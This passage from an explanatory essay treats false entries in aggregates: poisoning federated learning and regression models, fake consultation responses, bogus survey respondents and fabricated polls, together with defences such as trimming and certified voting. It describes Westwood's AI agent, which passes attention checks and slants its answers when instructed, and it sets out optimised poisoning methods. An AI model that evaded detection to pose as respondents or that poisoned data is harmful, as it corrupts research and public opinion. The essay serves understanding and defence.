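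Hijacked clients do more harm than fake ones partly because each one also removes an honest contributor. That effect is small here, since it only cuts the number needed for a 5% share from 179 to 170. Access to real data matters more, because an attacker can use it to work out what honest updates look like and then push the false updates as far from them as the rule allows. The fake clients in this study had no data and pulled the model towards a random one, so Multi-Krum easily identified their updates as outliers and left them out.

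One hijacked client was enough to remove most of that protection. The attacker trained an image generator on that client's photographs and gave the generated pictures to the fake clients, whose updates then passed as honest. When the attacker instead copied the photographs of five hijacked clients, the loss was only 6.5 points, because the updates were too alike. On the handwriting task, where norm bounding accepts every update after shrinking it, a few hijacked clients added much less to the attack.

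The comparison depends heavily on assumed prices. If half of all hacked devices ran the target application, 170 hijacked clients would cost $340 instead of $17,000. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large numbers of fake clients cannot get into well-protected systems such as Google's phone keyboard. For less protected systems, the mixed attack looks like the main worry, since it costs little more than using only fake clients and can do nearly as much damage as using only hijacked ones.

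### Controls, and what they cost honest people

Controls make fake accounts harder to create, but they also deter honest contributors. Suppose 53 fake accounts sit among 1,000 honest ones, so α is 5%. A tedious registration process that drives away half of the honest contributors and none of the fake accounts raises α to almost 10%. A control lowers α only if it removes a larger proportion of the fake accounts than of the honest ones.

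The most direct control is to check a passport or bank account and accept one entry per person. This shuts out people without documents, deters those who don't want their name attached to an opinion, and leaves the collector with personal data to protect. Even a perfect check doesn't stop identified contributors from lying, as the LIBOR banks did, or from acting together. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual responses to an Australian vaping consultation used text from an industry campaign's template. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny. Most of these people may well have existed and meant what they signed. Identity checks can't settle whether thousands of copies of one letter should count as thousands of opinions,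 because that depends on the purpose of the consultation.

Rate limits, which cap the number of entries from one internet address, are easy to set up and would have hindered the UK bots. A limit has to be fairly generous, though, because households, universities and mobile networks share addresses. If each address were allowed ten responses a day, an attacker could have sent all 90,835 responses over eight weeks from 163 addresses. Sending the 17,000 needed to erase the lead would have taken only 31 addresses. A limit of one response per address would have been much harder to evade, but it would have blocked everyone in a household after the first person responded.

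Many sites add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Solving it takes honest people time, and it can exclude those with poor sight. Maani and Gilmore think that rate limits and CAPTCHAs may make interference harder but do not remove the incentive for it. AI agents weaken both this control and the checks that caught the bots in 2023. An agent that operates a web browser submits the form in the normal way, and it can write a different comment in each of the consultation's 27 text boxes and spread its submissions over several weeks. The health department told *The Guardian* that its controls had worked effectively. That seems right for the bots it found, but it has no count of any it missed. Controls that depend on something scarce, such as money, documents or physical presence, should work better, because AI does not make those things much easier to obtain.

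If each entry carries a fee, honest contributors pay most of the money. An attacker who wants a 5% share of the entries needs one fake account for every 19 honest ones, so honest contributors pay £19 for every pound the attacker pays. With a refundable deposit, honest people lose only the use of their money for a while, but the collector has to decide which entries are false and will sometimes keep an honest person's deposit. Both fees and deposits exclude people with little money to spare, and they hardly deter an attacker with a lot at stake. Galton credited the sixpenny fee with keeping jokers out of the ox competition, but it would not have stopped anyone with a large bet on the result.

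Some systems admit new members only by invitation. An attacker can create any number of accounts that invite one another, but can persuade only a limited number of honest people to invite them. The false accounts tend to form a large cluster with few links to everyone else, and software can search for such clusters. Limiting the number of invitations per member is not enough, because if each member may invite five others, one attacker's account can grow to 781 in four rounds. The collector also has to limit how many accounts can descend from one member's invitations. Requiring invitations excludes newcomers who know no members, and searching for clusters can wrongly flag honest groups with few outside contacts, such as speakers of a minority language, because their accounts form the same pattern.

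Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different living person without revealing who that person is. In one version, people attend local meetings held at the same time, so nobody can attend two. This satisfies Douceur's condition that the tests be simultaneous. In another version, a device scans each person's iris. Meetings exclude people who can't travel or are working at that hour, and many people are reluctant to provide an iris scan. Neither version shows that the person who passed the test is the one who later sends the entries. People can lend their credentials, let an AI agent use them, or sell them, so an attacker can buy a false identity for whatever a seller will accept.

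A collector can also cap the total weight of each source instead of limiting the number of identities. A source might be an internet address, an employer, a branch of invitations or a group of devices that move together. If there are 1,000 honest sources of equal weight and the attacker controls ten, α is about 1%, however many accounts the attacker opens within those ten. The collector has to define a source well, because an attacker will try to look like many sources, and honest people who share a source lose influence. This loss can improve traffic data, because a rule that counted Weckert's 99 phones as one vehicle would also correctly count 60 passengers on a bus as one. But in a consultation, the same rule would give a large family or a university hall of residence the weight of one person.

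## Fake respondents in surveys and fabricated polls in polling averages

A national opinion poll usually has one or two thousand respondents, so an attacker can change its result with far fewer false entries than the UK vaping consultation would have required. In a poll of 1,500 people with a two-point lead (765 to 735), 31 added responses for the trailing candidate would reverse the lead (α = 2%).

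Most online polls are opt-in, meaning people volunteer through adverts, websites or email lists, often for a small reward. Some volunteers are bogus respondents, people or programs whose answers don't reflect anyone's sincere views or real circumstances. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports an estimate by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents gave untruthful or illogical answers. Most bogus respondents probably want the reward and don't care about the poll's result, but they can still distort it badly.

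Suppose 1% of people have a rare trait, 4% of a sample is bogus, and half of the bogus respondents tick "yes" when asked about the trait. Genuine respondents contribute 0.96 × 1% = 0.96 percentage points and bogus ones contribute 0.04 × 50% = 2 points, so the survey's estimate is about 3%. That is three times the true figure, and two in three "yes" answers are false. For a trait that 40% of people have, the same bogus respondents would raise the estimate only to 40.4%.

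Any follow-up question for people who ticked "yes" would then go to a group of respondents, two-thirds of whom would be fake. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported, based on an online survey, that some Americans were drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, attempts to replicate the finding revealed serious problems with data quality.

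Estimates for small demographic groups are distorted in the same way, because bogus respondents often lie about who they are. The Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, published in August 2026, finds that bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. Suppose a sample of 1,000 includes 40 bogus respondents and 48 genuine members of a small group. If half the bogus respondents claim to belong to that group, α is 4% for the whole survey but 29% for the group.

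### How weighting can multiply one respondent

Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in their sample. If young men make up 10% of the population but 5% of the respondents, each young man counts roughly double. The contaminated share is therefore the false entries' share of the total weight. In the poll of 1,500 above, 11 false responses with three times the average weight would reverse the lead.

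The best-known example involves a genuine respondent. In 2016 the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* ran a tracking poll that usually showed Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton when most other polls did not. *The New York Times* traced part of the difference to a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump. FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016) quotes the main figures from that analysis. The poll had about 3,000 panelists, and at times it gave this man 30 times the average weight and 300 times the smallest. He then had about 1% of the total weight, which fits the *New York Times* estimate that he could improve Trump's margin by one point. On his own, he also lifted Trump's support among black voters in the poll into double digits.

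His weight was so large because the poll weighted its sample to match very small groups. Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* quotes the example of men aged 18 to 21, about 3.3% of adult citizens. He belonged to several scarce groups at once, so the adjustments compounded.

The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016) replied that his effect on Trump's support was often less than a point. The two newspapers disagree less than it seems, because a one-point change in the margin is only about half a point in each candidate's share. Another young black man in the panel supported Clinton and pushed the result the other way when he took part. The Los Angeles Times also tested another disputed choice, weighting people by how they said they had voted in 2012. Removing that weight generally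 moved the result by one to two points, so the 19-year-old was probably not the main reason the poll differed from others.

A pollster can limit such effects by capping the weights, much as Huber's estimator caps distances. The poll's director, Arie Kapteyn, had decided against a cap because it could leave young people and African Americans underrepresented. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) quotes Kapteyn's explanation and recommends another method, multilevel regression and poststratification. The pollster fits a model that estimates each small group's opinion partly from similar groups, then combines the estimates in proportion to the groups' real sizes. A lone respondent still has some influence, but much less. As Gelman acknowledges, the method doesn't help if the sample as a whole has too many supporters of one candidate. An attacker would try to produce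 such a sample.

### An AI agent that passes the checks

Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple programs. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether these checks still work. He built an AI agent that uses a language model to read each question and choose an answer. Each run began with a random persona, including an age, sex, education, income, state and party, and the agent kept a record of its earlier answers. Westwood ran it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, passing 99.8% of them.

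The answers were also consistent with one another. Personas with higher incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports matches. But the agent named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

A short instruction to favour one party was enough to skew the agent's answers. Asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican candidate in 38% of runs without the instruction, 97% with a pro-Republican one and 1% with a pro-Democratic one. It still reported its assigned party, so weighting the sample by party would not have removed the bias. Agents without any such instruction may bias research too. In a replication of an experiment about attacking democracies and non-democracies, the agent guessed the purpose of the study in 85% of runs in one version and 96% in the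 other. Westwood warns that agents may give researchers the results they hope for.

Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many false responses it would have taken to change the leader in each. The number ranged from 10 to 52, or an α of roughly 0.6% to 3%. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response, so 52 would have cost $2.60.

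Westwood also calculates that 55 to 97 responses would have put the false leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These figures seem to be based on the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin of error for a lead is about twice as large, so a statistically convincing false lead would take about 90 to 135 responses.

The five cents presumably covers only running the agent, not the harder step of getting it into a poll. If a panel has 100,000 genuine members and invites a random selection to each poll, an attacker would need about 2,070 accounts in the panel to get 31 false responses alongside 1,500 genuine ones. The same accounts would then affect every poll drawn from that panel, however.

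In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that Westwood's agent completed questionnaires its maker had given it, and did not have to join a managed panel, build up a believable account history, or avoid checks designed to spot groups of accounts acting together. They also object that Westwood has not released the code, so nobody can reproduce the results. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The objection about access still seems right, because Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and have the panel select them, and the study measures what an agent could do once it was in.

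### How many online respondents are automated

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on real survey platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to several kinds of AI agent, 893 respondents on seven platforms, and 211 people they met in person.

More than 16% of the in-person group, all real people, failed some of the tests, so a researcher relying on those tests would have mistaken many humans for machines. Other tests caught hardly any agents. Five worked well, including one that analysed typing patterns. Zhang and colleagues flagged every response that failed at least one of these five.

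| Source of respondents | Responses flagged |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Most platforms supplied only about 100 respondents, so their figures could easily be wrong by several points. A person who pastes in text from elsewhere can also fail the same tests as an agent, so a flagged response did not necessarily come from an agent.

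The survey's last question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among flagged responses and 1.04 among the others. On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person figure. This is good evidence that flagged responses can move a result, but this question was easy to distort. People who let AI fill in their surveys probably do think it acceptable, so some of the flagged answers may have been sincere.

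All the agents that outside experts built without seeing the tests failed them. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed them, at a cost of $6.23 a response. Human participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that many such agents are in use, since their owners would lose money. That argument applies only to people who take surveys for the reward. Someone who wanted to reverse a two-point lead would need 31 responses, which would cost $193, a trivial sum for a political campaign or a foreign government. Keeping the tests secret is probably a better protection than the cost of passing them, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing the tests.

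An audit from April 2026 found less automation. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers contained text that a human probably had not written. On Mechanical Turk the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific paid for the audit, employed two of its authors, and owned the detection tool. Westwood pointed out this financial stake and said that outsiders could not check the tool. The audit also used only participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain why its figures are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues. But both studies found that Mechanical Turk was much worse than the other suppliers.

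### Careless and dishonest people

Andrew Gordon of Prolific, the audit's lead author, considers poor human data a bigger problem than AI agents. The responses the audit flagged were low-quality, but when the researchers gave chatbots the same survey, the chatbots did better than humans on nearly all measures. So Gordon suspects that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

Leib Litman, a psychologist who cofounded the survey company CloudResearch, has investigated who sends the bad data. The Association for Psychological Science describes studies from 2018 to 2023 of Mechanical Turk respondents with poor records. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Litman's team invited suspected bots to video interviews and found real people, many of whom spoke little English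 and wanted the money. The team also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk accounts.

These studies predate agents like Westwood's, and Litman's company sells screening services. But Westwood agrees that rushing through surveys for the reward is probably still the most common form of fraud. Many genuine participants also get help from chatbots. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

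A false entry has the same effect on the aggregate whether it comes from a person or a program. Careless people tend to make the same errors even though they don't coordinate, so their errors don't fully cancel out. They say "yes" too often and choose options near the top of a list.

### Three ways to screen them out

The Pew Research Center's 2026 study compared three methods on an opt-in sample of 11,114 American adults, surveyed in November 2024 just after the presidential election. Pew bought the sample through CloudResearch and kept everyone in it to calculate afterwards whom each method would have removed.

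One method was to ask trap questions with known answers. Ten per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, which would amount to more than 25 million American adults, but only a few hundred people have ever been there. Eight per cent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% said "yes" to at least one of the four questions.

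The second method was Sentry, a CloudResearch service that asks a few questions before the survey and inspects the respondent's device and connection. Nearly half of the sample failed at least one of its checks, most often because of a poor written answer.

The third method was voter-file matching. Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked for them in a commercial database of registered voters. About half of the sample agreed to give these details, and Pew found a match for 73% of those, or 36% of the whole sample.

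| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Lead for Kamala Harris over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Matching made the sample worse because it mainly removed honest people. Only 3% of those who declined to give their details said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Honest people had reasons to refuse, such as privacy, while bogus respondents seem to have given whatever details the survey asked for. Some of those details matched a real voter, though not necessarily the person answering. About 60% of the habitual yes-sayers remained after matching, compared with only about a third of everyone else. Matching therefore raised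 α, as did the tedious registration process described earlier.

In the last row of the table, every kind of screening moved the estimate further from the election result, which was a Trump win by about two points. The Pew Research Center explains this as two errors that had partly cancelled out. Genuine respondents in the sample included too many Harris supporters, while the worst bogus respondents favoured Trump. Those who said "yes" to at least ten questions preferred him by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, the same kind of respondent favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Pew suggests that many of them name whoever won. If so, screening would improve an estimate in some elections and worsen it in others, and a pollster can't judge a screening method by whether the final figure looks right.

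Pew's results are also weak evidence about AI agents. Its reviewers identified only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, and may have missed subtler ones. Trap questions worked because bogus respondents said "yes" to almost anything, whereas Westwood's agent never claimed to have done something impossible.

### What random recruitment prevents

Some pollsters draw addresses at random from a list of nearly all homes and write to the people who live there, instead of accepting volunteers. An attacker can't get into such a poll by opening accounts, because the pollster decides whom to invite. The United States has roughly 130 million households. If a pollster invites 10,000 of them, an attacker who controls the mail at 1,000 addresses would receive 0.08 invitations on average. Westwood thinks address-based samples are likely to be immune to the attack, and Pew, which recruits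 its main panel this way, calls them generally immune to bogus respondents.

Pollsters can calculate a margin of sampling error when they select households at random, because they know the chance of reaching each one. In an opt-in poll, those chances are unknown. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, as calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading".

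Random recruitment doesn't guarantee honest answers, however. People who receive an invitation can lie, answer carelessly or let a chatbot reply for them. In a 2023 Pew study, 1 to 2% of respondents from randomly recruited panels said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 8% of opt-in respondents. But the rare-trait calculation shows that even 1% of bogus respondents would add half a point to the measured rate of a trait that only 1% of people have. Many people also ignore the invitation, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Random recruitment is expensive too, which is why opt-in polls are so common.

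### Polls with no respondents at all

None of these methods helps if the polling firm invents its results. News organisations and specialist websites combine polls into averages, with each poll as one entry. In an equally weighted average of ten polls, one fabricated poll makes α 10%. If that poll puts a candidate's lead ten points below the true figure, the average lead falls by one point. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls with 1,500 respondents each, in which an attacker adds nearly 30 false responses to each of five polls. That also moves the average by about one point, but the attacker must get about 150 false respondents past five different firms. Many primaries have only a few polls, and one fabricated poll out of three makes α 33%.

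In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of the Los Angeles mayoral election, the race for governor of Nevada and the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin. The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and her campaign shared it as evidence of momentum. Within days the firm admitted that it had made up the results as a "social experiment" (Associated Press, *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys*, ABC News, 2026).

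Social media accounts that collect polls had shared the figures, but the main polling averages had excluded them. *The New York Times* and the polling website FiftyPlusOne noticed that the firm had not said who ran it, and it didn't answer their questions. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, warned that such checks could fail because a dishonest firm might have invented plausible answers.

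Another firm, Wedgewood Polls, had already done this. It first appeared in June 2026, and its polls entered the averages of *The New York Times*, FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's website. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the *Times* asked who the pollsters were, how they found, contacted and weighted respondents, and who paid for the work, and that Wedgewood answered. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) reports that FiftyPlusOne also confirmed that one of the two people Wedgewood named had worked in polling before. Wedgewood also raised money from donors, including the head of data science at another polling website.

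On 15 October, Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne what it said was raw data from its surveys. FiftyPlusOne investigated, found the data fraudulent, and sent the firm questions about it on 20 October. Wedgewood responded by announcing that it had fabricated almost all of its results, again as an experiment, but claimed that one Nebraska poll was real. *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) mentions a widespread suspicion that both firms hoped to profit by moving betting markets, but gives no evidence for it.

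By then the polls may have done some harm. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat who withdrew before a primary in Michigan, said that donations "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her support in single digits, and that reporters began asking whether she would leave the race. It is hard to know how much of this the poll caused, but donors and reporters were reacting to one poll, so averaging it with others did little to protect her.

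The false figures also spread from the averages to other sources. The group Innovating for the Public Good had been asking chatbots and search engines common voter questions about 63 races since July. It found Wedgewood's figures in 869 answers about 15 of those races (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). The answers mostly cited websites that list or average polls, and none cited Wedgewood's own site. A reader who compared several of these sources could easily have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

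Decision Desk HQ removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages after the admission, and other sites also deleted them. Aggregators could reduce the damage beforehand by giving new firms little weight or by using a median, though a median of three polls can still move a long way. Asking for raw data before including a new firm's first poll would be a stronger check, since Wedgewood lasted only five days after handing over its data. But an agent like Westwood's can produce thousands of coherent individual records, so raw data may become less useful as proof. Confirmation from someone outside the firm would be harder to fake. Radcliffe found that Median's Wisconsin poll left out details including the name of the company that had supplied part of the sample. An aggregator that has such a name can ask the supplier whether the survey took place.

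## How a few data points steer a fitted model

Every entry counts equally in an unweighted average, but some entries affect a fitted model far more than others, depending on where they lie relative to the rest. An attacker can exploit this by choosing where to put a false entry.

### One point with high leverage

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, chooses the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Suppose 99 honest points have x and y values that each average 0 with a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, so the fitted slope is zero. If an attacker adds one point at (a, c), the slope becomes

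ac / (100 + a²).

A false point at (20, 20) gives 400/500, or 0.80, so an attacker with an α of only 1% has made two unrelated quantities look closely related.

The false point has this effect because its x value is so far from the others, which statisticians call high leverage. For a line fitted to n points, the leverage of a point is

1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the mean of the x values and the sum runs over all the points. If a point's y value rises by one, the fitted line at that point rises by the leverage. The average leverage in this example is 0.02, and the false point's is 0.80.

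The line therefore passes fairly close to the false point, reaching 16.0 at x = 20. The false point's error of 4.0 is 2.9 times the standard deviation of the errors around the line. A rule that deletes points more than three standard deviations from the line would keep the false point, much as masking protects false entries in an average.

High leverage does no harm by itself. A point at (20, 0) lies on the honest line and leaves the slope at zero. A point at (0, 20) lies far from the line but has little leverage, so it raises the line by 0.2 without tilting it. The influence of a data point, meaning how much a fitted result changes when that point's weight changes slightly, combines the two. For the slope of a line, it is

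(x − x̄) × error / Σ(x − x̄)².

Capping large errors, as Huber's estimator does, helps less with a fitted slope than with an average. If the honest data are normal and the cap is 1.345σ, the point at (20, 20) still raises the slope to about 0.34, and a point at (100, 100) raises it to 0.99, because the cap limits a point's error but not its leverage. Rejecting any point with either value beyond ±3 works better, since the worst single point then changes the slope by only 0.08.

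### Finding the entries that a result depends on

A model fitted to honest data can also depend heavily on a few entries, but finding them by trial and error is slow. With 400 entries, checking every group of four would take more than a billion refits, or over 33 years at one second each. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) offers a faster method.

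The analyst gives every entry a weight of one, so that lowering a weight to zero removes the entry, and then uses calculus to estimate each entry's influence from the original fit alone. The analyst sorts the entries by influence and adds up the largest influences in the chosen direction until the predicted change is big enough to reverse the result's sign or remove its statistical significance. Finally, the analyst deletes those entries and refits the model. If the result does change, removing those few entries is enough to change it, although removing an even smaller group might be too.

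The refit matters because the shortcut can be badly wrong. In the example above, the false point's influence is 0.16, so the shortcut predicts that deleting it would lower the slope from 0.80 to 0.64, but the slope falls to zero. For a single point, the shortcut's estimate equals the true effect multiplied by one minus the point's leverage. In one complicated model that Broderick and colleagues tested, the shortcut predicted the wrong direction of change for a measure of how much effects varied between countries.

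They applied the method to several well-known economic studies. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Study and outcome | Original estimate | Entries dropped | Estimate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Medicaid lottery: share reporting health that is not poor, in percentage points | 2.9 (0.5) | 224 (0.96%) | −0.9 (0.4) |
| Oregon Medicaid lottery: days a month when poor health did not limit activities | 0.38 (0.16) | 74 (0.34%) | −0.01 (0.16) |
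| Mexican cash transfers: consumption of poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | −2.6 (3.5) |
| Mexican cash transfers: consumption of ineligible neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | −0.6 (6.8) |
| Mexican microcredit: business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 0.4 (3.2) |
| Mexican microcredit: business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 15 (0.09%) | 7.0 (2.5) |

In the microcredit data, dropping one household out of 16,561 changes the sign of the estimated effect on profit. That means little by itself, because the original estimate was not clearly different from zero. It is more worrying that dropping 15 households produces a statistically significant gain.

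The first Medicaid result seems more important. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and researchers compared winners with losers a year later. The estimated benefit was more than five standard errors from zero, yet dropping under 1% of the respondents changed the estimate to a significant harm. The estimated effect of cash transfers on the poor households that received them was much less sensitive to dropping data.

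The method picks the most damaging group of respondents after seeing the data, so these people may have answered as truthfully as the rest. Broderick and colleagues advise more care in applying a sensitive result to other populations, not discarding it. But someone with access to the database could get the same reversal by deleting the entries that the method drops. An attacker who could replace those entries with false ones would need to change no more than that number, and often fewer.

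### Why a small standard error does not protect a result

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between random samples from the same population. It equals a noise level divided by √n. For the slope of a line, the noise level is roughly the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the x values.

Deleting the most influential entries shifts the estimate by the same noise level times a number that depends mainly on the share deleted and does not shrink as n grows. For a 1% deletion, this number is 0.027 if the influences follow a bell curve and can be as high as 0.0995 for other shapes. In the bell-curve case, deleting 1% moves the estimate by 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 entries and by 27 with a million. That shift is larger than the usual 95% margin of error once there are more than roughly 5,400 entries.

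A result withstands the deletion of a few data points when the effect is large relative to the noise; a large sample alone is not enough. Removing outliers does not reliably fix this either. The cash transfer researchers had already excluded ineligible households with very high consumption, but deleting three of the remaining households made the effect on ineligible households statistically insignificant.

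Biologists face the same problem. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) compared gene activity in cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. Deleting less than 1% of the cells reversed the findings for thousands of genes, and deleting a single cell reversed them for hundreds. Researchers often summarise such findings by listing the ten groups of related genes that differ most, and deleting one cell could change two or three of the entries. Others have applied the method to leaderboards of AI models.

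### Choosing false points to do the most damage

An attacker can calculate where to put false points instead of guessing. This is an optimisation problem with two levels. At the inner level, the learner fits a model to all the points, honest and false, by minimising its usual measure of error. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the false points that make the resulting model as bad as possible:

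choose F to maximise damage(θ), where θ minimises error(H ∪ F, θ).

Here H is the set of honest points, F is the set of false ones, and θ stands for the fitted coefficients.

The example with one false point can be solved by hand. The inner level gives a slope of ac/(100 + a²). Suppose the collector accepts values from −20 to 20 and the attacker wants the steepest slope. The best choice is c = 20 and a = 10, which gives a slope of 1.0. That is steeper than the 0.80 from the point at (20, 20), even though the new point is closer to the honest data. Beyond a = 10, extra leverage mainly pulls the line closer to the false point, and a line needs less slope to reach a point farther to the right.

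With many false points and many variables, the attacker needs a computer. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) start with copies of honest records and change the outcome in each to the opposite end of its range. They calculate how a small change to each false record would alter the fitted model, change the record in the most harmful direction, refit, and repeat until the damage stops growing. (Attackers can search for harmful updates in federated learning in a similar way.)

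Researchers added false records to data about house prices, loan interest rates and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In the worst case, the model's average squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value. Under one common type of regression, when false records made up 20% of the warfarin data, the recommended dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. When they made up 8%, it changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

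These experiments used only 1,400 records from each data set, a third of them for training, and the models had up to 275 variables. Having so few records per variable probably made the models easier to steer.

### Refitting on the points with the smallest errors

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which extends the trimmed mean to regression. The collector first estimates n, the number of honest points. TRIM fits a model to n randomly chosen points, measures the error of every point, keeps the n points with the smallest errors, and refits. It repeats the last three steps until the fit stops improving.

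TRIM kept the average squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three data sets. Older methods did much worse. Regression with Huber's cap on errors sometimes did worse than no defence, in one case by a factor of 3.28, because the false points had high leverage or closely resembled honest ones.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. With one false point for every five honest ones, the best possible choice of n points gives a least-squares model whose average squared error on some subset containing 80% of the honest points is at most 1.25 times that of the unpoisoned model. The model could fit the remaining fifth badly. TRIM also may not find the best choice. In the example with 99 honest points, it would usually remove a false point at (20, 20), which tends to have the largest error. But a false point at (100, 100) pulls the line so close to itself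 that its error is only about 1, so TRIM would usually discard an honest point instead. The experiments avoided this problem by restricting every value to a fixed range.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), Wen, Zhao and colleagues developed an attack that causes larger errors with the same share of false points. They also argue that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially in the worst case, although Jagielski and colleagues never saw it take more than a few dozen rounds. Their defence, Proda, fits models to many small random groups of points and looks for the group with the smallest error, because at least one group is likely to contain no false points. If α is 20%, a group of ten has an 11% chance of containing no false points, and the chance that at least one of 50 such groups contains none is 99.7%. In *Data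 Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger presented another attack, which requires less knowledge of the model, and a defence that worked against both old and new attacks on 26 data sets.

### Voting among models trained on separate slices

A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against new ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack using up to a stated number of false entries can change a particular answer. One simple version divides the training data into separate slices, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each false entry is in only one slice, so it can change only one vote.

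Suppose a company has 1,000 emails that users have labelled as spam or genuine. It splits them into 25 groups of 40 and trains a spam filter on each group. When a new email arrives, 18 filters vote "spam" and seven vote "genuine". Each false entry can switch at most one vote, because it affects only one filter. Five false entries could narrow the vote to 13 to 12, and six could reverse the result. The result is therefore safe against any five false entries, or 0.5% of the data, whatever the attacker writes in them. Even a unanimous vote would be safe against only 12 false entries.

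The proof works only if adding an entry doesn't move other entries between slices. Software can ensure this by assigning each entry to a slice using a fixed calculation on its contents. Replacing an entry may then affect two slices, the one the old entry leaves and the one the new entry joins. The company could also assign emails by account, so that one account with hundreds of false entries would spoil only one vote, but an attacker with six accounts could still reverse the 18-to-7 vote. The guarantee is only that the false entries could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

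Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy, because each model sees so little of it. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who developed a version of this method in 2020, tested it on a standard set of small photographs. With 50 slices, the vote was right about 70% of the time, while a single network of the same kind trained on all the data was right roughly 90% of the time. For half of the test photographs, the guarantee covered at least nine images added to a training set of 50,000.

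Voting also loses rare but genuine information. If only ten of the 1,000 emails contain a new type of scam, at most ten of the 25 filters can learn to recognise it, and the other 15 can outvote them. Using fewer slices would help the filters learn, but the vote could then withstand fewer false entries.

### About 250 documents in a language model's training data

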